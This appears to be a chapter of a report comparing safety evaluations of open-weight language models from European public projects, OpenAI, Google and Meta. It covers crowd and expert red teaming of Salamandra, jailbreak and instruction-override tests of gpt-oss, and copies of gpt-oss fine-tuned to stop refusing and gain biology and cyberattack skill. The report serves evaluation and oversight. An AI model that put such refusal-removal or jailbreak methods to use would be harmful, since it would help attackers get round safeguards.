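| Galician | 2,667 | 386 |
| Basque | 2,227 | 382 |
| English | 1,867 | 254 |

Only about a tenth of the prompts are in English, whereas the RefusEU researchers found English-only training inadequate. Weapons account for 2,838 prompts, or 16%, so the developers evidently consider such requests a risk worth training against. These counts of training examples reflect the Center's effort but don't measure how often the model now refuses. The Center also cut the whole set of preference pairs by more than 80%, to about 73,000, and describes the new set as much better in quality. Attack success rates from before and after the change would show whether trading quantity for quality made the model safer.

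### The ALIA Challenge

The second ALIA Challenge opened red teaming to the public. Its online phase attracted 974 people, a second phase followed, and the results came in March 2026. A crowd this large can include people a research team would struggle to recruit, such as Basque nurses or Galician teenagers, and they can think of requests that no translated English collection contains.

The number of participants is weak evidence of the model's safety, however. To measure safety through a public contest, the organisers would need to count failed attempts as well as successful ones, and report both by language, type of harm and model version. Contests tend to reward successes, so players have little reason to record the refusals that came before a bad answer. Successful prompts are also useful seeds for the kind of safety training that the 2606 version received, but once developers have trained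 a model on them, they are no longer an independent test of that model.

### Ten testers in Spanish and Basque

In February 2025, ten people from the University of Seville and Mondragon University, in the Basque Country, tested Salamandra by hand. *Red Teaming Contemporary AI Models* (Romero-Arjona, Valle and colleagues, 2025) reports that five were professors with expertise in software testing, three were doctoral students, one was a statistician and one was a technician. The group spent two three-hour sessions trying to provoke biased or unsafe answers. They used the 7B instruct model, then the largest ALIA model made for conversation, and compared it with OpenAI's o3-mini and the much larger DeepSeek R1.

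They held 670 conversations and judged 254 of the outcomes inappropriate. The overall failure rate was 50.6% for Salamandra, 31.7% for DeepSeek R1 and 29.5% for o3-mini. The breakdown is more informative:

| Model and language | Bias | Safety | Other | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salamandra 7B, Basque | 54.5% of 44 | 83.3% of 36 | – | 67.5% of 80 |
| Salamandra 7B, Spanish | 39.1% of 87 | 54.2% of 72 | 22.7% of 22 | 43.1% of 181 |
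| DeepSeek R1, Spanish | 11.1% of 27 | 46.7% of 30 | 66.7% of 3 | 31.7% of 60 |
| o3-mini, Spanish | 21.6% of 125 | 35.1% of 208 | 18.8% of 16 | 29.5% of 349 |

Only Salamandra was tested in Basque, where it did worst, so its 50.6% is not a fair comparison with the other two models. Its rate in Spanish alone was 43.1%, still clearly worse than o3-mini's, particularly as o3-mini's test included a larger share of the harder safety conversations. If o3-mini's conversations had been split among the three columns in the same proportions as Salamandra's, its overall rate would have been about 27%.

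The comparison with DeepSeek R1 is less reliable. Its servers were overloaded for much of the sessions, which left only 60 conversations. If these were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 43%.

The failures varied widely in seriousness. When asked in Basque whether a Muslim or a Buddhist was more likely to be a terrorist, Salamandra answered "The Muslim". It also seemed to favour Ciudadanos, a defunct Spanish party, and sometimes made unproven criminal accusations against the government. One of the 14 safety topics covered drug abuse and weapons, but this was not a test of dangerous capabilities.

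Romero-Arjona and colleagues report nearly perfect agreement between testers and reviewers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.956, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the reviewers looked only at conversations that a tester had already marked as failures, so they could catch false alarms but not harmful answers that the tester had let pass.

The set-up also put Salamandra at a disadvantage. The testers ran it on their own machines or a university server without any added protection, whereas they used DeepSeek R1 through its official website and o3-mini partly through ChatGPT. Any filters on those services would have helped the companies' models.

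The Mondragon team, which did all the Basque testing, ran Salamandra with the program Ollama. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center now strongly discourages using Ollama with its 40B instruct model because compatibility problems can seriously degrade the output. Whether the 7B model had the same problems in 2025 is unknown. If it did, the software caused part of the gap between Basque and Spanish. The number of testers may also have contributed, since only three of the ten worked in Basque.

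The researchers conclude that Salamandra was immature and not a viable alternative to mainstream models. They had expected it to perform worst because of its size and the scale of its training, and the Center had not presented it as a competitor. Their conclusion was still right for a Basque town hall deciding in early 2025 whether to use Salamandra in a public chatbot.

### A better score in English

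Hernández-Cano and colleagues, who developed Apertus, report results for Salamandra 7B that look quite different. Its attack success rate on HarmBench was 14.5%, less than half that of Apertus 8B. But on their altered version of RealToxicityPrompts, Salamandra had a toxicity score of 4.2%, the highest of any model they compared and about twenty times that of either Apertus model.

The difference between 14.5% and 50.6% has several likely causes. HarmBench uses a fixed list of prompts, while the testers in Seville and Mondragon could change their approach when the model refused. The failures they counted also included prejudiced or politically slanted answers, which HarmBench doesn't cover. They also never tested Salamandra in English, but language is probably not the main cause, because the Center's own red teaming found that attacks in English succeeded at least as often as those in Spanish,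 and well over 14.5% of the time for several hazards.

Salamandra may also have been too weak for some of HarmBench's tasks. Llama Guard or a human tester can flag an answer that is both offensive and useless, but such an answer doesn't count as a success on HarmBench. The technical report offers some support for this explanation. An automatic judge accepted 70% of the 7B instruct model's answers to English maths problems, compared with 98% of EuroLLM 9B's. A model that gets nearly a third of such problems wrong will probably also answer some harmful requests badly.

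The toxicity score is consistent with this, since a model needs no skill to finish a sentence with an insult. RealToxicityPrompts contains no requests that a model could recognise and refuse, so refusals learned from instruction data offer little protection. At a rate of 4.2%, the model produces an offensive continuation about once in every 24 attempts, which a newspaper or school using it to complete text would notice within a day.

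These outside results all apply to the 7B model as it was in 2025, and the Center has since added an alignment stage to that model too. Romero-Arjona and colleagues have published their conversations, so anyone with enough computing power could ask the 2606 version of ALIA-40b the same Basque questions and see what difference 2,227 Basque safety prompts have made.

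## OpenEuroLLM: safety evaluation as a project goal

AI Sweden and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center are partners in OpenEuroLLM, which started in February 2025 and plans to deliver its final models in January 2028, so the work it had published by the end of 2026 is interim. Twenty universities, research institutes, companies and supercomputing centres take part. According to OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, and AMD Silo AI, owned by the chipmaker AMD, co-leads it. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM* puts the budget at €37.4 million. The EU contributes through its Digital Europe Programme.

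### A goal without named tests

One of the goals OpenEuroLLM lists on its website is more evaluation results in all 24 official EU languages, "including AI safety and alignment with the AI Act". If it published even one refusal test in all 24, ministries in countries such as Estonia and Malta would have a figure for their own language, which none of the other four developers has reported.

The goal does not specify which tests the project will run or when. The public timetable, OpenEuroLLM's *OELLM's Deliverables*, is only slightly more specific. These are the entries that bear on evaluation:

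| Due | Deliverable |
|---|---|
| 31 July 2026 | First models |
| 31 July 2026 | Evaluation code, to be published as open source |
| 31 January 2028 | Final models |
| 31 January 2028 | Report on training, with the details needed for regulatory compliance |
| 31 January 2028 | Evaluation report, covering "multilingual and regulatory aspects" |

None of the entries mentions safety, toxicity, bias or dangerous capabilities. "Regulatory aspects" could include safety tests, or it could mean checks on copyright and documentation. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen, which leads the work package on evaluation, describes the work as building efficient infrastructure and transparent methods for assessing multilingual models, and does not mention safety either. These are short public summaries, and the partners may have a more detailed internal plan.

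The evaluation report is due on the same day as the final models. If safety results appear only there, they will come too late for anyone outside the project to object before the release. The partners could still act on their own earlier results. In slides for a talk in Poznań, Hajič writes that the project releases models "based on evaluation results", which implies that a bad result could hold one back. But he gives no pass mark, and the evaluations he lists are standard benchmarks for base models, followed later by human-translated or human-inspected benchmarks in every language.

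### What the AI Act would add

Alignment with the AI Act sounds as if it would settle the matter, but the law's strictest testing duties probably don't apply to OpenEuroLLM's first model. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them and test them adversarially. It presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by six. For Prelude, the base model that OpenEuroLLM released in December 2026, this gives

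$$6 \times (9.1\times 10^{9}) \times 10^{13} \approx 5.5 \times 10^{23}$$

or about one eighteenth of the threshold. With the same amount of text, the consortium would need a model of roughly 170 billion parameters to reach it. OpenEuroLLM plans a larger model after Prelude but also reports that it needs more computing power for its final models, so a model of that size seems unlikely.

OpenEuroLLM could therefore comply with the Act without testing for dangerous capabilities. Its goal lists AI safety separately from the Act, so the project evidently intends to do more than the law requires, but it hasn't said what.

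### Research models and the first official one

Most of the models the project has released are research tools. OpenEuroLLM's *Release of 38 Monolingual 2.15B LLMs Trained on HPLT v2* (2025) describes 38 small models that it published in July 2025 with HPLT, another European language-data project. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens of one language so that researchers could compare languages and find out which tests work in them. The project then trained multilingual models on different mixtures of data to find the best share for each language. Its Hugging Face page also listed versions of OLMo 3, an open model from the US-based Allen Institute for AI, that the project had trained further on translated instructions.

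Prelude is the first official model in the promised family. Its checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training) were public in July 2026. The finished base model followed in December, four months after the deadline for first models.

| Release | Purpose | Evaluation reported | Safety, toxicity or bias results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 single-language models, July 2025 | Comparing languages and tests | Reading comprehension for 30 of the models | None in the release post |
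| Multilingual data-mixture models, by March 2026 | Choosing each language's share of the data | No scores in the first-year report | None in the first-year report |
| Prelude checkpoints, July 2026 | Studying how a model changes during training | Four unfinished sentences in each of 36 languages | None on the model card |
| Prelude 9B, December 2026 | A base for further training | Reading comprehension, knowledge, grammar, common sense and other skills | None in the announcement |

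The test used unfinished sentences such as "The capital of France is". OpenEuroLLM calls it a smoke test, a quick check that a checkpoint produces coherent text. The project also states that it applied no safety alignment.

OpenEuroLLM names five multilingual benchmarks for its finished model, Prelude, including Belebele for reading comprehension and Global MMLU, and adds in-depth evaluations in German, Norwegian and Finnish. Prelude did well on the multilingual benchmarks compared with other open models. The consortium warns that Prelude has had no alignment or safety filtering and has no refusal behaviour, and that people should not deploy it as a chatbot without further training and safeguards. This warning is clearer than the one on EuroLLM's model cards.

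OpenEuroLLM published no attack success rate, which is reasonable for a model that was never trained to refuse requests. But it could have included scores on RealToxicityPrompts, BBQ and WMDP (a test of hazardous knowledge), which all work on base models.

These results would matter more for Prelude than for a finished chatbot, because other developers are meant to build on it. A company choosing between Prelude and Apertus 8B as a starting point can compare their reading comprehension in dozens of languages. The Apertus team also reports a figure for hazardous knowledge, but OpenEuroLLM does not.

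### Two evaluation tools

The project has published more tools for running tests than most developers have. One of them schedules evaluations on several European supercomputers. In April 2026 it was called oellm-cli, and the oellm-eval framework that OpenEuroLLM links from the Prelude announcement appears to be the same tool under a new name. A researcher enters the names of the models and a group of tests. The tool detects which supercomputer it is running on, downloads the models and test data, submits the jobs and collects the scores in one table. It can also list failed tests so the researcher can rerun them.

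In the April version's instructions, OpenEuroLLM lists these ready-made groups:

- standard English benchmarks such as MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC
- reading comprehension in European languages (Belebele)
- translation into and out of English (FLORES-200)
- general knowledge in EU languages (Global MMLU)
- school mathematics in several languages (MGSM)
- common-sense reasoning in several languages
- INCLUDE, a collection of exam questions from many countries

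The tool has no group of tests for safety, toxicity or bias. Adding one would be easy because the tool relies on EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, an open library of tests that already contains ToxiGen and WMDP. Researchers can already request single tests by name, but a group would still help because the supercomputers' processors usually have no internet connection, and the tool is only certain to download data in advance for tests in a group. It would be harder to produce results in every official EU language, as the goal on the website requires, because ToxiGen and WMDP are in English.

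The second tool, JudgeArena, is for instruct models. As Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, explain, it brings together four benchmarks in which one language model judges the answers of two others. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts, m-Arena-Hard offers those in 23 languages, and MT-Bench has 80 conversations of several turns. The judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 10, and the tool converts the two scores into the probability that answer B is better than answer A:

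$$P(B \text{ better}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.3\,(s_B - s_A)}}$$

If A scores 5 and B scores 8, the probability is 71%.

All four benchmarks measure the quality of answers, which can conflict with safety. Suppose a user asks for a letter that tricks an elderly neighbour into revealing her bank details. Model A politely declines and model B writes a persuasive letter. A judge that rewards helpfulness might well give them those same scores of 5 and 8, ranking model B higher for helping with fraud. A developer who chose training methods by this measure alone could unknowingly make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

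JudgeArena could nevertheless become a basis for safety tests. Lushtaku and colleagues designed it so that people can add benchmarks and change the judge. It also records every setting, and such records would have cleared up some of the questions about other developers' scores. A safety version would need a different kind of verdict, though, because JudgeArena compares two answers, and one can win or tie even when both are harmful. To calculate an attack success rate, the judge would have to decide whether each answer is harmful on its own.

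The researchers also check whether a judge agrees with people in a given language before trusting its results there, a practice other developers would do well to copy. Agreement in English was low, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.08 and 0.17 for the judges they tested (1 is perfect agreement). When the researchers re-marked 200 examples in English and French themselves, they reached only 0.2, so much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in taste. None of the English results exceeds this human figure, although the researchers write that the judges outperform it.

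These low values may not apply to safety, because people may agree more readily about whether an answer is dangerous than about which of two holiday plans is nicer. But safety evaluation would face the same shortage of human judgements. Lushtaku and colleagues could check only languages with at least 100 human comparisons, which smaller EU languages are the least likely to have. To meet its goal in all 24 languages, OpenEuroLLM would first have to pay people to judge whether answers in Latvian, Irish and Maltese are harmful.

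### From base model to chatbot

When OpenEuroLLM announced Prelude, it promised an instruct version "in the next few weeks". That version will be the first official model on which refusal tests make sense, and so the first good opportunity to check whether the project is meeting the safety evaluation goal on its website.

In *oellm-9b-256k-sft*, the Hugging Face user birgermoell describes an instruct model already made from a Prelude checkpoint with about 1.3 million sample conversations, as part of an OpenEuroLLM experiment. For a second version, *oellm-9b-256k-simpo*, birgermoell trained the model further on pairs of better and worse answers. Both are on a personal account, and birgermoell presents them as research models rather than assistants. The two rounds of training took 20 hours in total on at most 16 graphics processors, whereas the consortium used 1,024 to train Prelude.

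Each card includes the line "No completed safety evaluation". birgermoell mostly tested memory and general skill. The first model found a hidden passphrase in all 40 test documents, some of them about 262,000 tokens long, but scored only 23.2% on a broad set of multilingual tasks. The second scored 21.6%.

The second model also shows that preference training does not always include safety training. Its preference training used roughly 1.1 million answer pairs drawn from exam questions in European languages. These pairs can teach a model to prefer a correct geography answer to a wrong one, but they teach it little about refusing to write a threatening letter. A user who read only that the model had been through preference training might assume it had learned to refuse such requests.

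The official instruct model may refuse more often from the start. The data sets on OpenEuroLLM's Hugging Face page include lmsys-chat-1m, which the EuroLLM team also used, and translated versions of Dolci, the instruction data for OLMo 3. If the English originals contain refusals, a model trained on the translations would learn to refuse in other languages too. Given the RefusEU results, this could be an advantage. But the model's refusals could also be stilted, and it could recognise American phrasings of a harmful request but miss the way a Finn or a Greek would put it. Only tests in those languages could show which happens.

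GeekRadar points out that researchers can put the same question to several checkpoints of Prelude, which is an open model, and see when a mistake first appeared. They could also run WMDP on these checkpoints to learn whether weapons-related knowledge built up steadily or rose sharply after a particular change in the data. Changes during the last fifth of training would be the hardest to explain, because OpenEuroLLM had not yet published the data for that phase, about two trillion tokens, when it released the model.

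## What OpenAI, Google and Meta report for their open-weight models

In August 2025, a month before the first Apertus release, OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b (about 117 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-20b (about 21 billion). It adapted copies of the larger model for misuse in biology and in cyberattacks, then measured how capable the copies had become. No European public developer had yet tried such a test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) summarises the results, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the study.

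Google and Meta have published open-weight models for longer. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) presents Gemma 4, the latest Google family, with up to 31 billion parameters. Meta, known for its Llama models, released a successor, Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, on 10 August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). All these new models have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

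### Filtering and bias

OpenAI filtered its training text for harmful content, and hazardous biological knowledge in particular, reusing a CBRN filter from an earlier model, GPT-4o. Wallace and colleagues add that the company cut several biology datasets by about half. The Apertus and ALIA teams describe no filter for hazardous biological knowledge.

Halving the biology data used to train gpt-oss seems to have achieved little. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that does about as well on general tests but whose biology data was not reduced. With refusals removed from both, the two models also did about equally well on biology. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways, and it doesn't test removing the data entirely. Still, a public developer that tries to keep weapons knowledge out of a model by changing its training data should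 test whether the model has that knowledge anyway.

For Gemma 4, Google DeepMind reports filters for personal information and unsafe text, but mentions none for weapons knowledge.

On BBQ, the test of social bias, OpenAI reports accuracy separately for ambiguous questions and for those where the text gives the answer. The larger gpt-oss model got 87% and 90% right, and the smaller got 79% and 89%. OpenAI calls its models about equal to o4-mini, which scored 82% and 95%, although the larger one did five points better on the ambiguous questions and five worse on the others. Salamandra 7B got only 4% of the ambiguous questions right in its developers' own test. Like the Apertus team, OpenAI publishes no bias score. Its model card has no test of spontaneous toxicity such as RealToxicityPrompts.

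The Gemma 4 report has no bias results. Google DeepMind warns that the models can reflect biases in their training data and encourages developers to monitor for them. This leaves small companies to measure bias that Google could have measured once for everyone.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

OpenAI used two sets of harmful requests. Its recent models pass nearly all of the older set, so it made a harder one with longer conversations that resemble real use. For the jailbreak test, it combined known jailbreaks with requests from the older set. Other language models judged the answers. The table shows the percentage of answers judged unsafe, converted from OpenAI's scores, so lower is better.

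| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older set, worst category for each model | 3.3 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Harder set: non-violent wrongdoing | 30.8 | 34.4 | 34.2 |
| Harder set: violent wrongdoing | 18.3 | 25.6 | 15.5 |
| Harder set: harassment and threats | 16.8 | 18.1 | 30.5 |
| Harder set: instructions for self-harm | 9.0 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Harder set: sexual content about minors | 3.3 | 13.4 | 13.8 |
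| Known jailbreaks, worst category for each model | 2.1 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing results on the harder test set, since the older set alone would have made the models look almost perfect. It acknowledges that the smaller model did worse than o4-mini on violent wrongdoing, but doesn't mention that the larger model also did worse.

The jailbreak results look far better than the 36% that Apertus 70B scored on HarmBench's human jailbreaks, but the two tests use different prompts and judges, and OpenAI tried its jailbreaks only on requests that its models almost always refuse without a jailbreak. A jailbreak invented after the release might work much more often. The card also has no test of unnecessary refusals.

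OpenAI also tested whether the models follow instructions that a deployer gives them before a conversation begins. Users tried to make each model say "access granted" after it had been told not to. The larger model followed the instruction in 78% of cases and the smaller in 64%, compared with 92% for o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI concludes that deployers may get less protection from such instructions than it gets with o4-mini.

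That finding is useful to public bodies, which are among the model's users. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* names AI Sweden as an early partner.

Google DeepMind covers the same topics in a few sentences and gives no rates. It reports major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, minimal violations of its policies and few unjustified refusals. It tested the models without any external filters, which is the right choice for open-weight models. But Google doesn't say how many prompts it used or what it counts as minimal. In the same document, it gives Gemma 4 31B's rating by human users as 1,451, plus or minus 8, so it can evidently publish a figure with a margin of error.

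Outside results suggest caution about such verdicts. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google called the previous generation's violation rate low overall, yet Gemma 3 27B complied with 29% of the direct HarmBench requests in the Apertus team's comparison. Both statements can be true, because Google tested against its own policies with its own prompts. Google published neither those prompts nor a figure, so outsiders cannot tell where the two tests differ.

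### Copies of gpt-oss adapted for misuse

Refusal tests measure only the released version of a model, so Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker with technical skill and a large budget who could alter such a model but not build one from scratch. They made one copy as capable as possible in biology, another as capable as possible in cyberattacks, and a third altered only to stop refusing requests. OpenAI has not released any of the three.

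The study goes further than the later tests of Apertus 1.5, in which the Swiss team removed refusals but did not try to add dangerous skills. If an attacker can do both, testing a model with only its refusals removed may underestimate the danger.

OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding when a model could contribute to severe harm. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get otherwise. The researchers also compared the copies with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High.

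Five tests in biology came with human scores for comparison:

| Test | Questions | Human score | Adapted gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biological risk | Written answers on five stages of creating a threat | About 20% for experts | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple choice, on things people usually learn only by doing the work | 63% for the expert at the 80th percentile; 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two |
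| Virology troubleshooting | 350 questions about laboratory problems | 40% on average | Above |
| ProtocolQA | 108 short answers about errors in published procedures | 42% for the median expert; 54% for the experts' consensus | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answers about errors in 52 unpublished procedures | 36.4% for the expert at the 80th percentile | Below |

The first row shows that a model that refuses to answer may still be able to answer well once adapted. The released model scored about zero on the long-form questions because it always refused, while the adapted copy did better than the experts.

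The adapted copy was much weaker at finding out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this copy stayed below the High level in both biology and cyberattacks. For biology, the conclusion rests largely on the two tests of laboratory procedures, since the copy did well on textual knowledge. Laboratory procedures are a reasonable place to look for a bottleneck, but no one in the study used the model to carry out an experiment. The tests can therefore show that the model lacks a skill a novice would need, but they give only indirect evidence of how much it would help that novice.

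OpenAI published human scores and described the experts. For ProtocolQA, they were 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. OpenAI's two documents describe the 54% score on ProtocolQA differently. The card calls it the experts' consensus score, while Wallace and colleagues call it the score at the 80th percentile. The model scored below 54%.

### Slightly ahead of other open models

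The copy adapted for biology scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. It scored about the same as Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly higher than DeepSeek on ProtocolQA, and it was statistically indistinguishable from all three open-weight models on the long-form questions.

On TroubleshootingBench, however, both the adapted copy and the original gpt-oss did significantly better than the three open rivals. Wallace and colleagues still conclude that the release adds at most a small amount of biological capability to what people could already download. They argue, with good reason, that an attacker could probably get more out of the rival models than the scores suggest, because those models were not adapted or given the same tools. But this unequal treatment also leaves the size of the real gap unknown, and TroubleshootingBench was the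 only laboratory-procedure test built from material that none of the models could have found online.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons with existing models have a further weakness. If every new open-weight model scored three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge, no release would look like a significant step, but the tenth would be 30 points above the starting point. They therefore recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well.

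### Cyberattacks

For cyberattacks, OpenAI used more than 100 public hands-on hacking tasks, known as "capture the flag" challenges. It ran each challenge 16 times and reported the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. The usual way to estimate that is

$$\mathrm{pass@}12 = 1 - \frac{\binom{16-c}{12}}{\binom{16}{12}}$$

where *c* is the number of successful runs. If a model succeeds once in 16 runs, the estimate is already 75%. The measure is deliberately generous to the model, which suits a safety test because many attackers can try again.

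On challenges for professionals, the adapted cyber copy scored three percentage points below o3. Any improvement from the adaptation was slight and within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. They say that making so many attempts might be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

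OpenAI also built five simulated networks in which a model must carry out an operation from start to finish. No model completed any of them unaided. According to the card, none succeeded with hints either, but Wallace and colleagues write that the models scored zero unless they had hints. Their study used a near-final version of gpt-oss rather than the released one, which may explain the difference.

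Most of the model's failures came from mismanaging its time, having trouble with its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking. This explains why specialised training helped so little. But the result may not remain reassuring, because a later model that was better at long tasks could do much better on these networks without any training in cyberattacks.

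OpenAI also checked whether the released models could do AI research and software engineering well enough to speed up AI development, the third danger in its framework. The released models did no better than OpenAI's existing closed models, and the researchers saw no need for an adapted copy.

### What outside reviewers changed

Before publication, OpenAI had the method reviewed by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities; SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks; and the researcher Daniel Kang. The reviewers saw an early draft and some unpublished details, and could question OpenAI's researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

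Some of the changes affected the evidence itself. OpenAI added a troubleshooting test based on unpublished procedures, apparently TroubleshootingBench, and replaced an outdated virology test. It also explained its human scores more clearly and separated refusals from wrong answers, so that refusals could no longer be mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

The company also lists three urgent recommendations that it rejected. The first was to apply a stronger test set-up to every evaluation, and the second concerned how to compare refusals by open and closed models. The third was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap. Since the model fell short on ProtocolQA, keeping the test made a verdict of "below High" easier to defend. The new test also supported that verdict, so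 it doesn't depend on ProtocolQA alone.

SecureBio also ran its own tests, in which the adapted model generally did better than an unaltered DeepSeek R1-0528 but was less reliable and thorough than o3, according to the card. Wallace and colleagues report that it performed about as well as o3 on average in SecureBio's four automated tests, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek. The card also covers manual red teaming and longer tasks, which may have revealed weaknesses that the automated tests missed.

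SecureBio finished its tests before Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, so only OpenAI's tests support the claim that these two models had caught up with the adapted gpt-oss. That claim is central to OpenAI's argument that the release changed little.

Outsiders can repeat only part of this work. They have the released weights, and ProtocolQA and the capture-the-flag challenges come from public sources, but the adapted copies and some of the biology questions are rightly kept private because they could help an attacker. OpenAI partly makes up for this by publishing the expert objections it rejected and its reasons, which lets readers challenge its reasoning.

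### Gemma's test results from 2024 to 2026

Google published more about dangerous capabilities for its older open-weight models than it does in the report on its newest:

| Report | Knowledge of CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2024 | Multiple-choice test; verdict only | Capture-the-flag tests, with scores |
| Gemma 3, 2025 | Multiple-choice test; verdict only | No test reported |
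| Gemma 4, 2026 | No test reported | No test reported |

In *Gemma 2* (2024), Google reports that the 27-billion-parameter model did significantly better than an older, smaller Gemma model on the easier hacking challenges in its tests. Google also tested Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 on their knowledge of biological, radiological and nuclear risks, using its own multiple-choice questions, and of chemical hazards, using a question set by Macknight and colleagues. It concluded that both models' knowledge was low in all these areas.

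The reports don't give a score to explain "low", which could mean 30% or 55%. Outsiders can compare Apertus 1.5's WMDP scores with other models' scores, but they can't do that with Google's verdict.

In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a report on one of its closed models, Google explains that the multiple-choice questions test knowledge that an attacker would need but that would not be enough on its own. A low score is therefore reassuring, but a model that scores well needs harder tests. Multiple-choice questions are a sensible first check for a small developer, provided it decides beforehand what to do if the model does well.

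Gemma 4 is the kind of model for which that second step matters. Google gave Gemma 3's improvement in science as its reason for testing weapons knowledge. Gemma 4 improved far more:

| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 42.4 | 84.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.1 | 80.0 |
| Terminal Bench Hard (difficult tasks on a command line) | 4.0 | 36.0 |

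Part of the gain comes from Gemma 4's ability to reason at length before it answers. The model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, labels the Gemma 3 results as having no such thinking mode. But someone who misuses Gemma 4 can switch the mode on too. The smallest Gemma 4 model, with an effective 2.3 billion parameters, scored 43.4% on GPQA Diamond, slightly above the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model scored higher than gpt-oss-120b, which scored 80.1% without tools. Google's verdict on Gemma 3 therefore provides no assurance about Gemma 4. OpenAI considered a model with about the same scientific knowledge important enough for a worst-case study.

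Google may still have run the tests. In the Gemma 4 report, it claims that the models went through the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini, its closed family, and refers to its Frontier Safety Framework, the counterpart to OpenAI's rules. The evaluations for Gemini 2.5 included multiple-choice and open-ended questions about CBRN weapons. Google ran each multiple-choice set 100 times with the options in a different order, which reduces the kind of position bias that affected the smallest Salamandra model.

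The Gemini report also defines the level of capability that would concern Google as significant help for a poorly equipped attacker that substantially increases their ability to cause mass casualties. Gemini 2.5 did not reach that level, but Google found its technical answers accurate and detailed enough that they might lower some barriers. Google could have published any equivalent findings for Gemma 4 in a paragraph. For that model, the company mentions its internal safety teams but no outside reviewer.

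### Uplift trials for Llama 3 and a new report for Muse Spark

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) describes two uplift studies, a more direct method that Meta had tried in 2024.

In the cyber study, 62 volunteers from Meta, half experienced in offensive security and half novices, attacked a simulated target using only the internet. They then attacked a different target of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama 3 405B. Neither the experienced volunteers nor the novices did significantly better with the model. Everyone used the model second, so practice could have made it look more helpful than it was, and a slightly harder second target could have hidden some of its benefit.

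In the other study, teams of two with little or moderate relevant training had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had Llama 3 with search and other tools. Specialists scored the plans for qualities such as scientific accuracy and likelihood of success. Access to Llama 3 made no significant difference to the scores. Because the teams only wrote plans, the study could have missed help that matters only in the laboratory. But it measured what people could do with the model, which OpenAI's and Google's question sets did not.

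Meta's Llama 3 studies examined more than how often the model refuses, although Meta did not adapt the model for misuse before running them. Wallace and colleagues therefore give earlier developers too little credit when they cite the Llama 3 and first Gemma papers as examples of releases that estimated harm from refusal rates.

Meta published less with Llama 4 in April 2025. The model card describes expert-designed tests of whether the models could help with CBRNE attacks, and other tests of whether they could automate cyberattacks or exploit security flaws. Meta concludes that Llama 4 does not plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks, but gives no scores for either kind of test. As with Gemma 3, readers therefore can't judge how close the models came to being dangerous.

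Meta produced Muse Glimmer by distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger model, in this case one from the Muse family. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers Muse Spark, a larger model that Meta first released without open weights. The report describes the tests before deployment, compares Muse Spark with Meta's risk thresholds and with similar models, and explains who decided to release it.

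Those results are only indirect evidence about Muse Glimmer. A distilled model usually knows less than the original, so a reassuring finding about dangerous knowledge in Muse Spark would probably also apply to the smaller model. The same reasoning doesn't extend to safeguards. For example, Meta describes how it protects Muse Spark's weights from theft, but such protection is meaningless for a model anyone can download. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* appears alongside commands for running the model in local programs such as llama.cpp, where Meta can't filter requests or withdraw access. A worst-case test of Muse Glimmer would need an altered copy of that model.

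The question will become more pressing if Meta publishes the larger model's weights, because Meta could no longer argue that the downloadable model was much smaller than the one it had assessed. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, promised an open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2.

### Dangerous capabilities in other languages

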